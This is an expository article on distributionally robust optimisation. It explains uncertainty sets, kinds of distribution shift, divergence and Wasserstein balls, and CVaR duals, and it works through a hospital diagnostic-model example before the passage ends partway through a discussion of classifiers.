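# Distributionally robust optimisation with user-specified uncertainty sets: using domain knowledge to decide which distribution shifts count

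## What does distributionally robust optimisation do, and what is an uncertainty set?

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is a method for choosing a decision or predictive model when the exact probability distribution of future data is unknown. The user specifies a set of distributions that might occur, called the uncertainty set or, in much of the literature, the ambiguity set. The user then works out how each candidate decision or model would perform under the distribution in the set that is worst for it, and picks the candidate with the best worst-case performance.

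Herbert Scarf usually gets the credit for distributionally robust optimisation, according to Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*. In 1958 he studied a newsvendor who must order stock while knowing only the mean and variance of demand. Erick Delage and Yinyu Ye later gave the method its present name. Rahimian and Mehrotra (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, note that this name has since become the dominant one. Machine-learning researchers took up the method because models are often used on data unlike their training data. For example, a hospital may buy a diagnostic model that another hospital developed, or change its own practices. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, point out that ordinary training gives no protection against such a mismatch.

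### From the average to the worst case

Write X for a model's inputs, Y for the label it should predict, θ for its adjustable parameters and ℓ for the loss, a number that measures how wrong a prediction is. P is the distribution behind the training data, the nominal distribution. Ordinary training looks for the lowest average loss under P:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{P}\left[\ell(\theta; X, Y)\right]$$

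Nobody can observe P itself, so in practice the average runs over the training sample, a procedure that statisticians call empirical risk minimisation.

An average can hide large differences. For example, a model might diagnose a disease partly from whether a clinician has ordered a laboratory test. Clinicians order the test mostly for people who look ill, so the order itself is a clue to the disease, whatever the result. Suppose half of the patients are sick, and clinicians test 27% of the healthy and 73% of the sick. These testing rates follow a simulation in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022). The losses below are invented for illustration.

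| Patients | Probability under P | Average loss | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, untested | 0.365 | 0.1 | 0.0365 |
| Healthy, tested | 0.135 | 0.6 | 0.0810 |
| Sick, untested | 0.135 | 0.9 | 0.1215 |
| Sick, tested | 0.365 | 0.3 | 0.1095 |
| All | 1 | | 0.3485 |

The model does well on patients who fit the usual pattern and very badly on sick people who haven't been tested. That second group is 13.5% of the total, so it has little effect on the average of 0.3485. It would have a larger effect at a hospital that tested less.

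There is some evidence that changes of this kind matter in practice. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four deployed clinical AI systems in one large healthcare organisation, whose models were not changed during the study. Worsening performance was more strongly and consistently associated with changes in the availability and timing of data than with changes in the patient population. The sample is small, and the associations may not be causal.

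DRO puts a second optimisation inside the first. With 𝒰 for the uncertainty set,

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sup_{Q \in \mathcal{U}}\ \mathbb{E}_{Q}\left[\ell(\theta; X, Y)\right]$$

The inner part (sup, or supremum) is the model's largest average loss under any distribution Q in the set, or the ceiling those losses approach if there is no largest. This is the model's worst-case risk. The outer part minimises that risk over the possible models.

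Suppose the user of the diagnostic model thinks three hospitals are possible: the home hospital, one that tests only half of its sick patients but is otherwise identical, and one where 70% of patients are sick and clinicians test at the home hospital's rates. The model's average losses there are 0.3485, 0.4175 and 0.3939, so its worst-case risk over the three is 0.4175. A rival model ignores testing and has a loss of 0.4 on every patient. Ordinary training selects the original model because its loss at the home hospital is lower (0.3485 against 0.4). DRO selects the rival because its worst-case risk is lower (0.4 against 0.4175), although patients at the home hospital then get somewhat worse diagnoses.

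But if the user removes the under-testing hospital from the set, the original model's worst-case risk drops to 0.3939 and DRO selects that model again. The only difference is the user's opinion about what could happen, since the data and the two models are the same as before.

A model's worst-case risk over the uncertainty set is an upper bound on its average loss at deployment, as long as the deployment distribution lies inside the set. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, observe that the DRO solution gives the smallest such bound. The bound is not guaranteed to hold for distributions outside the set.

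Rahimian and Mehrotra's review explains the two extreme cases. If the set contains only the true distribution, DRO reduces to minimising the average loss. If the set contains every distribution over the possible outcomes, DRO becomes classical robust optimisation, which minimises the loss in the worst outcome. For the diagnostic model, that outcome would be a hospital where everyone is sick and nobody gets a test, with a loss of 0.9. Most practical sets fall between these extremes, and most of those contain every distribution within a chosen distance, called the radius, of P.

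### Three uses of the worst case

The same formula serves purposes that call for quite different sets.

When the goal is to train a model for shifted data, the radius reflects how far the user thinks the distribution may shift. Li and colleagues bound a trained model's excess loss under a given target distribution. For ordinary training, part of the bound grows in proportion to the distance between the training and target distributions. For DRO, the distance that matters is between the target and the nearest distribution in the uncertainty set, which is zero if the set contains the target. A larger radius can reduce this distance, but it also increases a penalty in the bound. Duchi and Namkoong acknowledge that the DRO formulation does not by itself guarantee better performance than ordinary training under shifts milder than the worst case.

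Evaluation drops the outer minimisation. The model is finished, perhaps someone else's product, and the user wants to know only

$$\sup_{Q \in \mathcal{U}}\ \mathbb{E}_{Q}\left[\ell\right]$$

An outside reviewer is in this position in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2020). Testing a model on independent datasets from many hospitals is expensive, and some datasets would be unethical to collect. For example, a lender cannot force customers to vary their spending to see how a loan model responds. The reviewer instead calculates the worst-case loss from the one available dataset. The calculation also yields the worst-case distribution, which a developer can inspect for weaknesses. Here, a mistake in the uncertainty set may mislead people about the model without making the model itself worse. Thams and colleagues warn that if the specified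 shifts miss important real-world changes, the worst-case loss will look too good.

The remaining use involves no shift. Even if the model will work in the same population that supplied its training data, the developer has only a finite sample of that population, and a model that looks best on a sample usually looks better than it is. Operations researchers call this the optimizer's curse, and machine-learning researchers call it overfitting. A small uncertainty set around the sample can allow for the error. *Statistics of Robust Optimization* (2016), the standard example, uses worst-case and best-case values over such a set to build confidence intervals for the lowest achievable average loss under the true distribution. The set's radius is a constant ρ divided by the number of samples. For a one-sided 95% upper bound, ρ is about 2.71, a quantile of the chi-squared distribution, so the radius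 is about 0.0027 for 1,000 patients and 0.000027 for 100,000. The coverage becomes exact as the sample grows.

So the radius goes to zero as data accumulate, as it should, because sampling error does too. For real shifts, Duchi and Namkoong keep the radius fixed. A million more records from the home hospital would give no information about how clinicians elsewhere order tests. According to Li and colleagues, most existing theoretical guarantees require the radius to go to zero. Those guarantees concern overfitting, so a user worried about another hospital cannot simply rely on them. Domain knowledge applies to the other two uses, where no amount of data from P can determine which distributions the set should contain.

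Corrupted training data is another problem, and a larger radius does not obviously fix it. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas, 2025) distinguishes corruption, which happens before the model is fitted, from sampling error and from shift, which happens afterwards. Some forms of DRO can make the problem worse because they put extra weight on extreme data points, and corrupted records are often extreme.

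### Which part of the distribution may change?

A distribution over several variables, a joint distribution, splits into factors. For the label Y and the test order O,

$$P(Y, O) = P(Y)\,P(O \mid Y)$$

P(Y) is a marginal distribution, which gives the share of patients who are sick, tested or not. P(O | Y) is a conditional distribution, which gives how often clinicians test sick patients and how often they test healthy ones. The table's 0.135 for sick and untested patients is the product 0.5 × 0.27. This split is useful because someone who knows hospitals may have a firm opinion about whether testing habits vary more than disease rates, even if they have none about "distributions near P".

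Subbaswamy and colleagues write the general version as P(Z) P(W | Z) P(V | W, Z). The user chooses the immutable variables Z, whose distribution stays fixed, and the mutable variables W, whose distribution given Z may change. V contains the remaining variables, whose distribution given W and Z also stays fixed. In the example, Z is disease status, W is the test order and V would include the test result. Because test results keep the same relation to disease and testing, a change in testing rates alters the sizes of the four groups in the table but not their losses.

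The usual names for shifts say which factor moves.

| Shift | What changes | What stays fixed | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | All variables together | Nothing in particular | Any new sizes for the four groups |
| Marginal | Some variables alone, such as P(Y) | The other variables given these | 70% of patients are sick; testing rates stay at 27% and 73% |
| Covariate | The inputs, P(X) | The label given the inputs, P(Y \| X) | 80% of patients have a test; 73% of tested patients are still sick |
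| Conditional | Some variables given others, such as P(O \| Y) | The variables it conditions on, P(Y) | Clinicians test half of the sick; half of patients are still sick |

Covariate shift is the special case of marginal shift in which the distribution of the inputs changes. Label shift is a change in the label's marginal distribution, as in the table's second row. According to *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026), these two are the most popular assumptions in the field because they are intuitive and computationally manageable, but critics have called both insufficient for common tasks.

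The patient example, with the test order as the input, shows why. Suppose a hospital moves from testing 50% of all patients to testing 80%. Under covariate shift, tested patients remain 73% likely to be sick and untested patients 27%, so the share of sick patients must rise from 50% to about 64%, even though ordering tests doesn't make people ill. A change in testing policy instead leaves the disease rate the same and changes the probability of disease given the test order. At the hospital that tests only half of its sick patients, the chance that a tested patient is sick falls from 73% to 65%, and for an untested patient it rises from 27% to 41%.

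Covariate shift is a reasonable assumption in other settings. In *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020) accept it when human annotators label each input by looking at it. They doubt it for predicting reoffending, because unmeasured circumstances such as income affect the label and differ between groups.

A conditional distribution can also change while the marginal stays the same. Teisseyre and Mielniczuk (2025), in *A generalized approach to label shift*, give the example of a disease that affects 20% of younger and 40% of older people in one population, and 10% and 50% in another. If each population has equal numbers of younger and older people, the overall rate is 30% in both, so monitoring that rate alone would not reveal the shift.

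### The density ratio

To compute a loss under a shifted distribution Q, it is enough to reweight outcomes under P, provided that every outcome possible under Q is also possible under P. The weight is the density ratio w = Q/P, and

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[\ell] = \mathbb{E}_{P}[w\,\ell]$$

At the hospital that tests half of its sick patients, untested sick patients make up 25% of all patients instead of 13.5%, so each gets a weight of 1.85. Tested sick patients make up 25% instead of 36.5%, so each gets a weight of 0.68. Healthy patients keep a weight of 1. Multiplying each group's contribution in the first table by its weight and adding the results gives 0.4175. This calculation uses no records from the new hospital.

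Reweighting can only change how often things happen. Subbaswamy and colleagues give the example of an emergency department whose data cannot show how a model would do in intensive care, because some events there never occur in an emergency department. Large weights cause trouble well before that point, since a few unusual patients then decide the whole estimate. (Some uncertainty sets do allow outcomes that P rules out, and those need other tools.)

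The ratio also lets us express an assumption about which factors may change as a condition on the weights. The weights must always average 1 under P, or Q would not be a distribution. If only the share of sick patients may change, the weight depends on disease status alone. For example, if 70% of patients are sick under Q, the weight is 1.4 for every sick patient and 0.6 for every healthy one. Under covariate shift, the weight depends on the inputs alone. If only the testing rates may change, the weights must average 1 among the sick and again among the healthy, as they do in the example above, where 0.27 × 1.85 + 0.73 × 0.68 equals 1 up to rounding. These conditions limit which factors can shift, while a cap on distance from P limits the size of the shift.

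## Which distributions lie inside an L1, divergence or Wasserstein ball?

A ball contains every distribution within a given radius of P, so the distance determines which shifts count as small. L1, Kullback–Leibler and chi-squared distances depend on how often each outcome occurs under P and under another distribution Q, and the worst cases in their balls are mostly reweighted versions of the data. Wasserstein distance depends on how far outcomes have to move to turn P into Q, so the worst case in a Wasserstein ball can include outcomes unlike any in the data.

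All the balls in this section surround the joint distribution, and any variable may change. Here z is a complete outcome (one combination of inputs and label), and ℓ(z) is a fixed model's loss on it. Researchers often describe the inner maximisation as an adversary choosing the distribution Q to maximise the model's expected loss.

### Divergence balls

An f-divergence measures how far the density ratio w = Q/P strays from 1. The user picks a convex function f with f(1) = 0 and averages it under P:

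$$D_f(Q\,\|\,P) = \mathbb{E}_P\left[f(w)\right]$$

The ball of radius r contains every Q with a divergence of at most r. The table gives the three usual choices of divergence and, for the patient example, the divergence of each of the two other hospitals from the home hospital.

| Divergence | f(w) | Hospital that tests half of its sick patients | Hospital where 70% are sick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | ½\|w − 1\| | 0.115 | 0.200 |
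| Kullback–Leibler (KL) | w log w − w + 1 | 0.059 | 0.082 |
| Chi-squared | (w − 1)² | 0.134 | 0.160 |

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. It is half the L1 distance, so a total variation ball of radius 0.1 is an L1 ball of radius 0.2. Within that ball, the share of sick patients can rise from 50% to at most 60%, so both of the other hospitals lie outside it.

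KL and chi-squared balls contain only reweightings of P. If a distribution gives positive probability to an event that has zero probability under P, its divergence is infinite, because their functions f grow faster than any straight line as w increases. It therefore lies outside every ball of finite radius.

Total variation needs an extra rule to exclude distributions that give probability to unseen outcomes. Its f grows linearly, so such an outcome adds only a finite amount to the divergence, and a ball of radius 0.1 contains distributions that give it a probability of 0.1. Kuhn and colleagues note that most of the literature uses a restricted ball, which excludes these distributions. Suppose the home hospital never has unreadable test results, and the model's loss on them would be 2. The unrestricted ball then allows a worst-case loss of 0.5385, compared with 0.4285 for the restricted one.

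The order of the two distributions also matters for KL. If the user measures the divergence of P from Q instead, the ball can include distributions with unseen outcomes, but it excludes any distribution that gives zero probability to an outcome that P contains. Kuhn and colleagues call this version the likelihood ambiguity set because, for discrete data, it contains the distributions that make the observed sample sufficiently likely.

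### The worst case in an L1 ball

Moving a small amount of probability ε from outcome a to outcome b raises the average loss by ε(ℓ(b) − ℓ(a)). In total variation, the move costs ε whichever two outcomes are involved. So the adversary gains most by taking probability from the outcome with the lowest loss and giving it to the one with the highest. This leads to a greedy solution:

1. Sort the outcomes by loss.
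2. Remove a total probability of r (half the L1 radius), starting with the lowest-loss outcome and emptying each one before going on to the next.
3. Add all of it to the highest-loss outcome.

In the patient example, healthy untested patients have the lowest loss and sick untested patients have the highest. With a total variation radius of 0.1, the adversary moves 0.1 of probability mass from healthy untested patients to sick untested patients.

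| Patients | Loss | Probability under P | Probability under Q | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, untested | 0.1 | 0.365 | 0.265 | 0.73 |
| Sick, tested | 0.3 | 0.365 | 0.365 | 1 |
| Healthy, tested | 0.6 | 0.135 | 0.135 | 1 |
| Sick, untested | 0.9 | 0.135 | 0.235 | 1.74 |
| Average loss | | 0.3485 | 0.4285 | |

The worst-case loss is 0.3485 + 0.1 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.4285. At this imaginary hospital, 60% of patients are sick, and clinicians test 61% of the sick and 34% of the healthy. The disease rate and both testing rates have all changed, because the ball limits only the total change.

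A radius of 0.2, just large enough to contain both of the other hospitals, gives a worst case of 0.5085. At a radius of 0.365, the adversary has moved all the probability from healthy untested patients to sick untested ones. Beyond that, it has to take probability from sick tested patients, which adds only 0.6 per unit of probability moved instead of 0.8. At 0.865 every patient is sick and untested, so a larger radius changes nothing.

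These figures use each group's average loss for every patient in the group. If losses vary within groups and the adversary can also pick out the worst-served individuals, the worst-case loss is higher. Robust planning methods, which choose sequences of decisions, use the same greedy step.

### Capping the density ratio

Another way to limit the adversary is to cap every weight at 1/β, where β is a proportion between 0 and 1. The set then contains every Q with Q/P ≤ 1/β, which are exactly the distributions of subpopulations that make up at least a share β of P. With β = 0.75, for example, no kind of patient can become more than a third more common. Subbaswamy and colleagues point out that this set is also a ball, with the logarithm of the largest density ratio as its distance and log(1/β) as its radius.

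The adversary's problem is to choose the weights:

$$\sup_{w}\ \mathbb{E}_P[w\,\ell] \quad \text{subject to} \quad 0 \le w \le \tfrac{1}{\beta},\quad \mathbb{E}_P[w] = 1$$

This has one unknown weight for every outcome. An equivalent problem, its dual, has only one unknown number. To derive it, take any number η. Because the weights average 1,

$$\mathbb{E}_P[w\,\ell] = \eta + \mathbb{E}_P[w(\ell-\eta)] \le \eta + \tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_P\left[(\ell-\eta)_+\right]$$

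where (x)₊ means x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The inequality holds because the most harmful choice gives the full weight 1/β to every outcome with a loss above η and no weight to any outcome below it. Every η therefore gives an upper bound on the worst case, and the best bound comes from the η that makes the right-hand side smallest.

That best bound is exact. Choose η so that at most a share β of outcomes have a larger loss, and at least a share β have a loss of η or more. Give weight 1/β to outcomes above η, zero to those below, and to those exactly at η whatever weight makes the average 1. Outcomes at η add nothing to the term E[w(ℓ − η)], so the two sides of the inequality are equal. The result is

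$$\sup_{Q/P\,\le\,1/\beta}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] = \inf_{\eta}\left\{\eta + \tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_P\left[(\ell-\eta)_+\right]\right\} = \mathrm{CVaR}_\beta(\ell)$$

The worst-case weights are zero outside the worst share β of outcomes and scaled up within it, so the worst-case loss is the average loss over that share. This average is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure used in finance.

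For the diagnostic model with β = 0.75, the worst three-quarters of patients are everyone in the three higher-loss groups plus enough healthy untested patients to make up the remaining 0.115 of the population. Their losses contribute 0.3235 in total, and dividing by 0.75 gives a worst-case loss of 0.4313. The dual gives the same value at η = 0.1, where the average of (ℓ − 0.1)₊ is 0.2485 and 0.1 + 0.2485/0.75 = 0.4313. Choosing η = 0.3 instead gives 0.462, a valid but looser bound. If β falls to 0.5, the worst-case loss rises to 0.543.

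The dual is convenient for training because a developer can minimise over θ and η together. Its drawback is that, at any given η, only examples with a loss above η affect the model's update. When β is 0.1, roughly nine-tenths of the training data have no direct influence at each step, so the model effectively learns from a much smaller dataset.

CVaR also gives the L1 result in a single formula. Kuhn and colleagues prove that, for a total variation ball of radius r, the worst-case loss is

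$$r\cdot \ell_{\max} + (1-r)\cdot \mathrm{CVaR}_{1-r}(\ell)$$

The adversary takes the share r of probability with the lowest losses and moves it to the highest loss. The first term is the contribution of the moved share, and the second is the contribution of the rest. For r = 0.1 the formula gives 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3761 = 0.4285, as before. For the restricted ball, ℓ_max is the highest loss that can occur under P, and for the unrestricted ball it is the highest loss on any possible outcome.

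### KL and chi-squared worst cases

The same approach works for other divergences, with a second unknown λ that acts as a price on divergence. Kuhn and colleagues give the general dual for divergence balls that exclude unseen outcomes:

$$\inf_{\eta,\ \lambda\ge 0}\left\{\eta + \lambda r + \mathbb{E}_P\left[\lambda f^*\!\left(\tfrac{\ell-\eta}{\lambda}\right)\right]\right\}$$

Here f\*(t) is the largest value of tw − f(w) over non-negative weights w, the most the adversary can gain from one outcome after paying for the divergence. (At λ = 0 the last term takes its limiting value.) For KL, f\*(t) is eᵗ − 1. Solving for η leaves a search over one number:

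$$\inf_{\lambda>0}\left\{\lambda r + \lambda\log\mathbb{E}_P\left[e^{\ell/\lambda}\right]\right\}$$

The worst-case weights are proportional to e^(ℓ/λ), so they increase smoothly with the loss. A larger radius means a smaller λ, which puts more weight on the worst outcomes.

A KL radius r is hard to picture, but it corresponds to a shift in the mean when the data are normally distributed and the loss is linear. Kuhn and colleagues show that the worst-case distribution then has the same covariance as the original, and only the mean changes. In one dimension, the mean moves by √(2r) standard deviations. A radius of 0.05 therefore allows a shift of about 0.32 standard deviations, or nearly five years if patients' ages have a standard deviation of 15 years.

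For chi-squared, a direct argument is easier. The increase in average loss equals the covariance under P between the weight and the loss. A covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, and the variance of the weights is the chi-squared divergence itself. So

$$\sup_{\chi^2(Q,P)\le r}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] \le \mathbb{E}_P[\ell] + \sqrt{r\,\mathrm{Var}_P(\ell)}$$

The two sides are equal if the weights that increase linearly with the loss are all non-negative, which they are when the radius is small enough. Training against such a ball then means minimising the average loss plus a penalty on how much the loss varies between patients.

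The next table compares the worst-case weights in four balls around the home hospital. Their radii give similar worst-case losses.

| | L1, radius 0.2 | KL, radius 0.05 | Chi-squared, radius 0.1 | Density ratio cap, β = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, untested | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Sick, tested | 1 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 1.33 |
| Healthy, tested | 1 | 1.25 | 1.29 | 1.33 |
| Sick, untested | 1.74 | 1.73 | 1.65 | 1.33 |
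| Share of patients who are sick | 60% | 56% | 57% | 67% |
| Worst-case loss | 0.4285 | 0.4378 | 0.4339 | 0.4313 |

The losses differ by less than 0.01, but the hospitals that produce them are quite different. The L1 adversary changes only two of the four groups, while the KL and chi-squared adversaries change all four a little. Under the density ratio cap, the adversary treats the three higher-loss groups alike because each reaches the cap. A developer who uses the worst-case distribution to list the model's weaknesses would get a different list from each ball.

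### Wasserstein balls

The limits of reweighting are most obvious when data contain continuous measurements. Almost no future patient will match a past patient exactly in age, heart rate and blood chemistry. Reweighting past patients can't represent a shift such as a new laboratory's readings all being slightly higher. The total variation distance between a sample and the continuous population that produced it is 1, the maximum. KL and chi-squared balls around the sample exclude that population at every radius.

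The Wasserstein distance treats a slightly different reading as a small change. Kuhn and colleagues use the standard picture of two piles of sand. To turn P into Q, someone must move sand from each place where P has too much to places where Q needs more. The user chooses a distance d between outcomes, and the Wasserstein distance is the total cost of the cheapest plan:

$$W_1(Q,P) = \inf_{\gamma}\ \mathbb{E}_{\gamma}\left[d(Z,\hat Z)\right]$$

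A plan γ pairs each original outcome Ẑ, distributed as P, with a destination Z, distributed as Q. If every patient's reading goes up by 0.5 units, the Wasserstein distance is 0.5. It is also 0.5 if half of the readings move by 1 unit each and the rest stay put, provided no other plan has a smaller average move. Other versions average the p-th power of the distance each outcome moves and take the p-th root, so longer moves count for more when p = 2.

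Total variation is a special case of the Wasserstein distance. If moving a unit of probability between any two different outcomes has a transport cost of 1, however far apart they are, the minimum total cost equals the total variation distance. The adversary in the patient example moved probability at this flat rate.

For a general transport cost c and radius r, the dual is

$$\sup_{Q:\ \text{cost}\,\le\, r}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] = \inf_{\lambda\ge 0}\left\{\lambda r + \mathbb{E}_P\left[\sup_{z}\ \ell(z) - \lambda\,c(z,\hat Z)\right]\right\}$$

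It holds under mild conditions on the loss. The number λ is again a penalty, this time per unit of transport. For each observed outcome Ẑ, the adversary picks the destination z with the highest loss after subtracting the transport penalty. It can choose z from all possible outcomes, including ones that P never produces, so it can create new cases.

However, the number of new cases is limited. Kuhn and colleagues report that when a worst-case distribution around N records exists, there is one with at most N + 1 points. The adversary moves each record whole, except that one may have to be split between two destinations. When no worst-case distribution exists, the adversary can approach the highest loss by moving a shrinking share of probability further away. It can move a share of 0.001 a distance of 1,000 times the radius without exceeding the budget.

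### When does a Wasserstein ball become a penalty on the model's weights?

Suppose the loss changes by at most L for each unit of distance. No transport plan with an average distance of r or less can then raise the average loss by more than Lr, so

$$\sup_{W_1(Q,P)\le r}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] \le \mathbb{E}_P[\ell] + L\,r$$

For a linear model such as logistic regression, if the inputs can move but the labels can't, L is the size of the weight vector θ, measured in the norm dual to the user's distance. With Euclidean distance, L is the Euclidean length of θ. If the distance between two patients is the largest difference in any single input, L is the sum of the absolute weights, which is also the penalty used in the lasso.

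For a logistic regression with weights 0.3 and 0.4 on two inputs, the worst-case loss in a Wasserstein ball of radius 0.1 is 0.05 above the average loss if distance is measured in a straight line, and 0.07 above it if distance is the larger of the differences in the two inputs. Here, training against the worst case is the same as ordinary training with a penalty on large weights, which developers have long used to reduce overfitting.

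This equivalence holds only if the upper bound is exact. Kuhn and colleagues trace the first such result to logistic regression and describe extensions to many other linear prediction models, including some with non-convex losses. For logistic regression with W₁ and fixed labels, the bound is exact when inputs can take any value, because the adversary can move the inputs of a tiny share of patients so far that the loss there climbs at nearly its steepest rate. If inputs have natural limits (a heart rate can't be negative), the penalty may overstate the worst case. It can also do so for a neural network, whose steepest slope may occur far from any real data and is difficult to compute.

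In an investment problem, as the Wasserstein radius goes to infinity, the robust choice is to divide the money equally among all available assets, regardless of the return data.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training trains a model on inputs altered to make it fail, such as an image with small changes to its pixels. The developer usually replaces each training example with the input within a distance ε that gives the highest loss. This is DRO with a transport cost that is zero for moves up to ε and infinite for longer ones.

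An ordinary Wasserstein ball instead limits the combined movement of all examples, so the adversary can leave most of them alone and move a few a long way. Kuhn and colleagues describe the worst-case distribution as an attack on the model and samples from it as adversarial examples. But such an attack is tailored to one model. To find attacks that fool many models, they suggest letting the adversary choose a distribution first and then choosing the model in response.

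Some balls allow both small movements and reweighting. In a Lévy–Prokhorov ball of radius r, the adversary can move every outcome by up to r and also relocate a share r of the probability anywhere. The worst-case loss follows the earlier formula for total variation, except that the CVaR term uses each outcome's highest loss within distance r.

All of these balls depend on a meaningful distance between outcomes. Images and laboratory values have reasonable candidates. Michel (2021), in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing in the Face of Distributional Shift*, points out that text has no standard distance, since it isn't clear how to measure efficiently how similar two sentences are in meaning. For mixed data, someone has to decide how many years of age are equivalent to one test order. Users can set these equivalences variable by variable, but the radius then means little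 to anyone who doesn't know them.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the largest difference between two distributions' averages of any function in a chosen class of smooth functions. An MMD ball can also contain distributions that give probability to unseen outcomes. If the loss is a multiple of a function in the class, the worst-case average loss over the ball is at most the average loss at its centre plus the radius times that multiple.

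### The balls compared

The last column assumes a fixed model. Training also requires an outer minimisation of the worst-case risk over θ. For any of these balls, that risk is convex in θ if the loss is, but convexity doesn't help when the inner problem is too hard to solve.

| Ball | What it permits | What the radius means | How hard the worst case is to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 (total variation) | Moving probability between any outcomes; unseen outcomes only in the unrestricted version | Twice the share of probability that may move | Easy: sort the losses |
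| KL | Reweighting, with weights that increase exponentially with the loss in the worst case | An average log density ratio; √(2r) standard deviations for the mean of a normal distribution | Easy: search over one number |
| Chi-squared | Reweighting, with weights that increase in a straight line with the loss at small radii | Variance of the density ratio | Easy: a formula at small radii, otherwise a search over two numbers |
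| Density ratio cap | Any subpopulation with a share of at least β | 1/β is the most by which any outcome can become more common | Easy: average the worst share β of losses |
| Wasserstein | Moving outcomes, including to unseen values | Average distance moved (for W₁), in the user's units | Easy for many linear models; generally hard for neural networks, which need an approximate search around each example |
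| MMD | Any change, including unseen outcomes, that keeps the averages of the chosen functions close | Largest permitted change in those averages | An upper bound is easy if the loss fits the function class; the exact value is often harder |

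## Why can an unrestricted set be too conservative?

Critics often call a ball around the joint distribution too conservative, which can mean three things. The worst-case loss may be far higher than the model's loss under any shift that could happen. A model trained against the set may be less accurate on ordinary data. Or the worst-case distribution may describe something impossible, such as a hospital that no clinician would run. These problems often occur together, but a set can have one without the others.

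### A bound that is too loose

Suppose three people evaluate the diagnostic model, all with a total variation radius of 0.1. The first thinks anything could change, the second thinks only the testing rates could change, and the third thinks only the disease rate could change.

| What may change | Patients who are sick | Sick patients tested | Healthy patients tested | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
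| Nothing (home hospital) | 50% | 73% | 27% | 0.3485 |
| Anything | 60% | 61% | 34% | 0.4285 |
| Testing rates only | 50% | 53% | 27% | 0.4085 |
| Disease rate only | 60% | 73% | 27% | 0.3712 |

In the joint ball, as before, the adversary adds 0.8 to the loss per unit of probability moved. If the disease rate can't change, the adversary's best move is to stop testing some sick patients, which adds 0.6 per unit, compared with 0.5 for testing more healthy patients. If only the disease rate can change, the extra sick patients are tested at the usual rate and have an average loss of 0.462. They replace healthy patients, whose average loss is 0.235, so each unit adds 0.227.

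Someone who is sure that all hospitals test alike but uses the joint ball therefore overstates the possible increase in loss by a factor of 3.5. The worst-case hospital in the joint ball has a believable disease rate and believable testing rates, but it isn't one of the hospitals this person is asking about, because it tests differently.

DRO selects the rival model, which has a loss of 0.4 on every patient, if anything can change or if only testing rates can change. If only the disease rate can change, it selects the original model. In that case, using the joint ball would protect against a change in testing that won't happen, and would raise the average loss at the home hospital from 0.3485 to 0.4.

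However, the tighter bound on the loss, 0.3712, is guaranteed only under the restriction that testing habits don't change. If they do change, the loss can reach 0.4085 within the same radius.

In some problems, an unrestricted set makes the worst-case loss infinite. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (Chen, Berrett and colleagues, 2026) studies sets in which a small share ε of future cases can be anything. The worst-case loss is (1 − ε) times the average loss plus ε times the largest possible loss. If a model predicts house prices and the loss is the squared error, the loss may have no upper limit, in which case even an ε of 0.1% makes the worst case infinite.

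Their remedy is to learn from the data a region that contains most of the distribution, and to allow arbitrary cases only inside it. They bound the contribution from outside the region separately, using an assumption about the distribution's moments. The amount of data limits how much of the distribution the region can be proven to contain. With 1,000 records set aside for choosing the region and 95% confidence, the method can certify, at best, that no more than 4.3% of the distribution lies outside it.

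### A worst case that could not happen

As an uncertainty set grows, it soon includes unrealistic hospitals. In their testing simulation, Thams and colleagues hold the disease rate fixed and let the adversary pick any 20% of the sick patients and any 20% of the healthy ones. In the worst case, clinicians test every healthy patient and no sick ones, and the model's accuracy falls to 16%, from 75% on the original distribution.

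At the home hospital, clinicians test 27% of healthy patients and leave 27% of sick patients untested. If an uncertainty set lets either group become 1/0.27 = 3.7 times as common, it includes shifts in which clinicians test every healthy patient or leave every sick patient untested. Choosing 20% subpopulations allows a factor of 5, which is more than enough.

This set fixes everything except testing habits, so correctly identifying the part of the distribution that changes isn't enough to rule out absurd changes in it. The bound is still valid, since the model will do at least as well in any realistic hospital in the set, but a bound of 16% is almost useless to a buyer. And a developer who looks for weaknesses to fix in the worst-case distribution will find one that no patient will ever encounter.

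Divergence and Wasserstein balls were partly a response to this problem. According to Kuhn and colleagues, early DRO research mostly used sets defined by moments such as the mean and variance. Very different distributions can share the same moments, so these sets include implausible distributions however much data the user has. With a ball, the user can at least make the set smaller by reducing its radius.

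### Why a ball may not help a classifier

A ball can allow so many distribution shifts that the classifier with the lowest worst-case loss is also the one with the lowest average loss. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, prove three theorems about this for an f-divergence ball that contains only reweightings of P.

Their first theorem concerns the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a correct one, so that the average loss is the error rate. Write R(θ) for a model's error rate under P and R_adv(θ) for its worst-case error rate over the ball. For any two models with R_adv(θ₁) < 1,

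$$R_{\text{adv}}(\theta_1) < R_{\text{adv}}(\theta_2) \iff R(\theta_1) < R(\theta_2)$$

If the worst-case error rate R_adv(θ₁) is 1, every model with an ordinary error rate at least as high as that of θ₁ also has a worst-case error rate of 1. The same relation holds for error rates measured on a sample. So ranking models by worst-case error gives the same order as ranking them by ordinary error, except that models whose worst-case error rate is 1 are tied.

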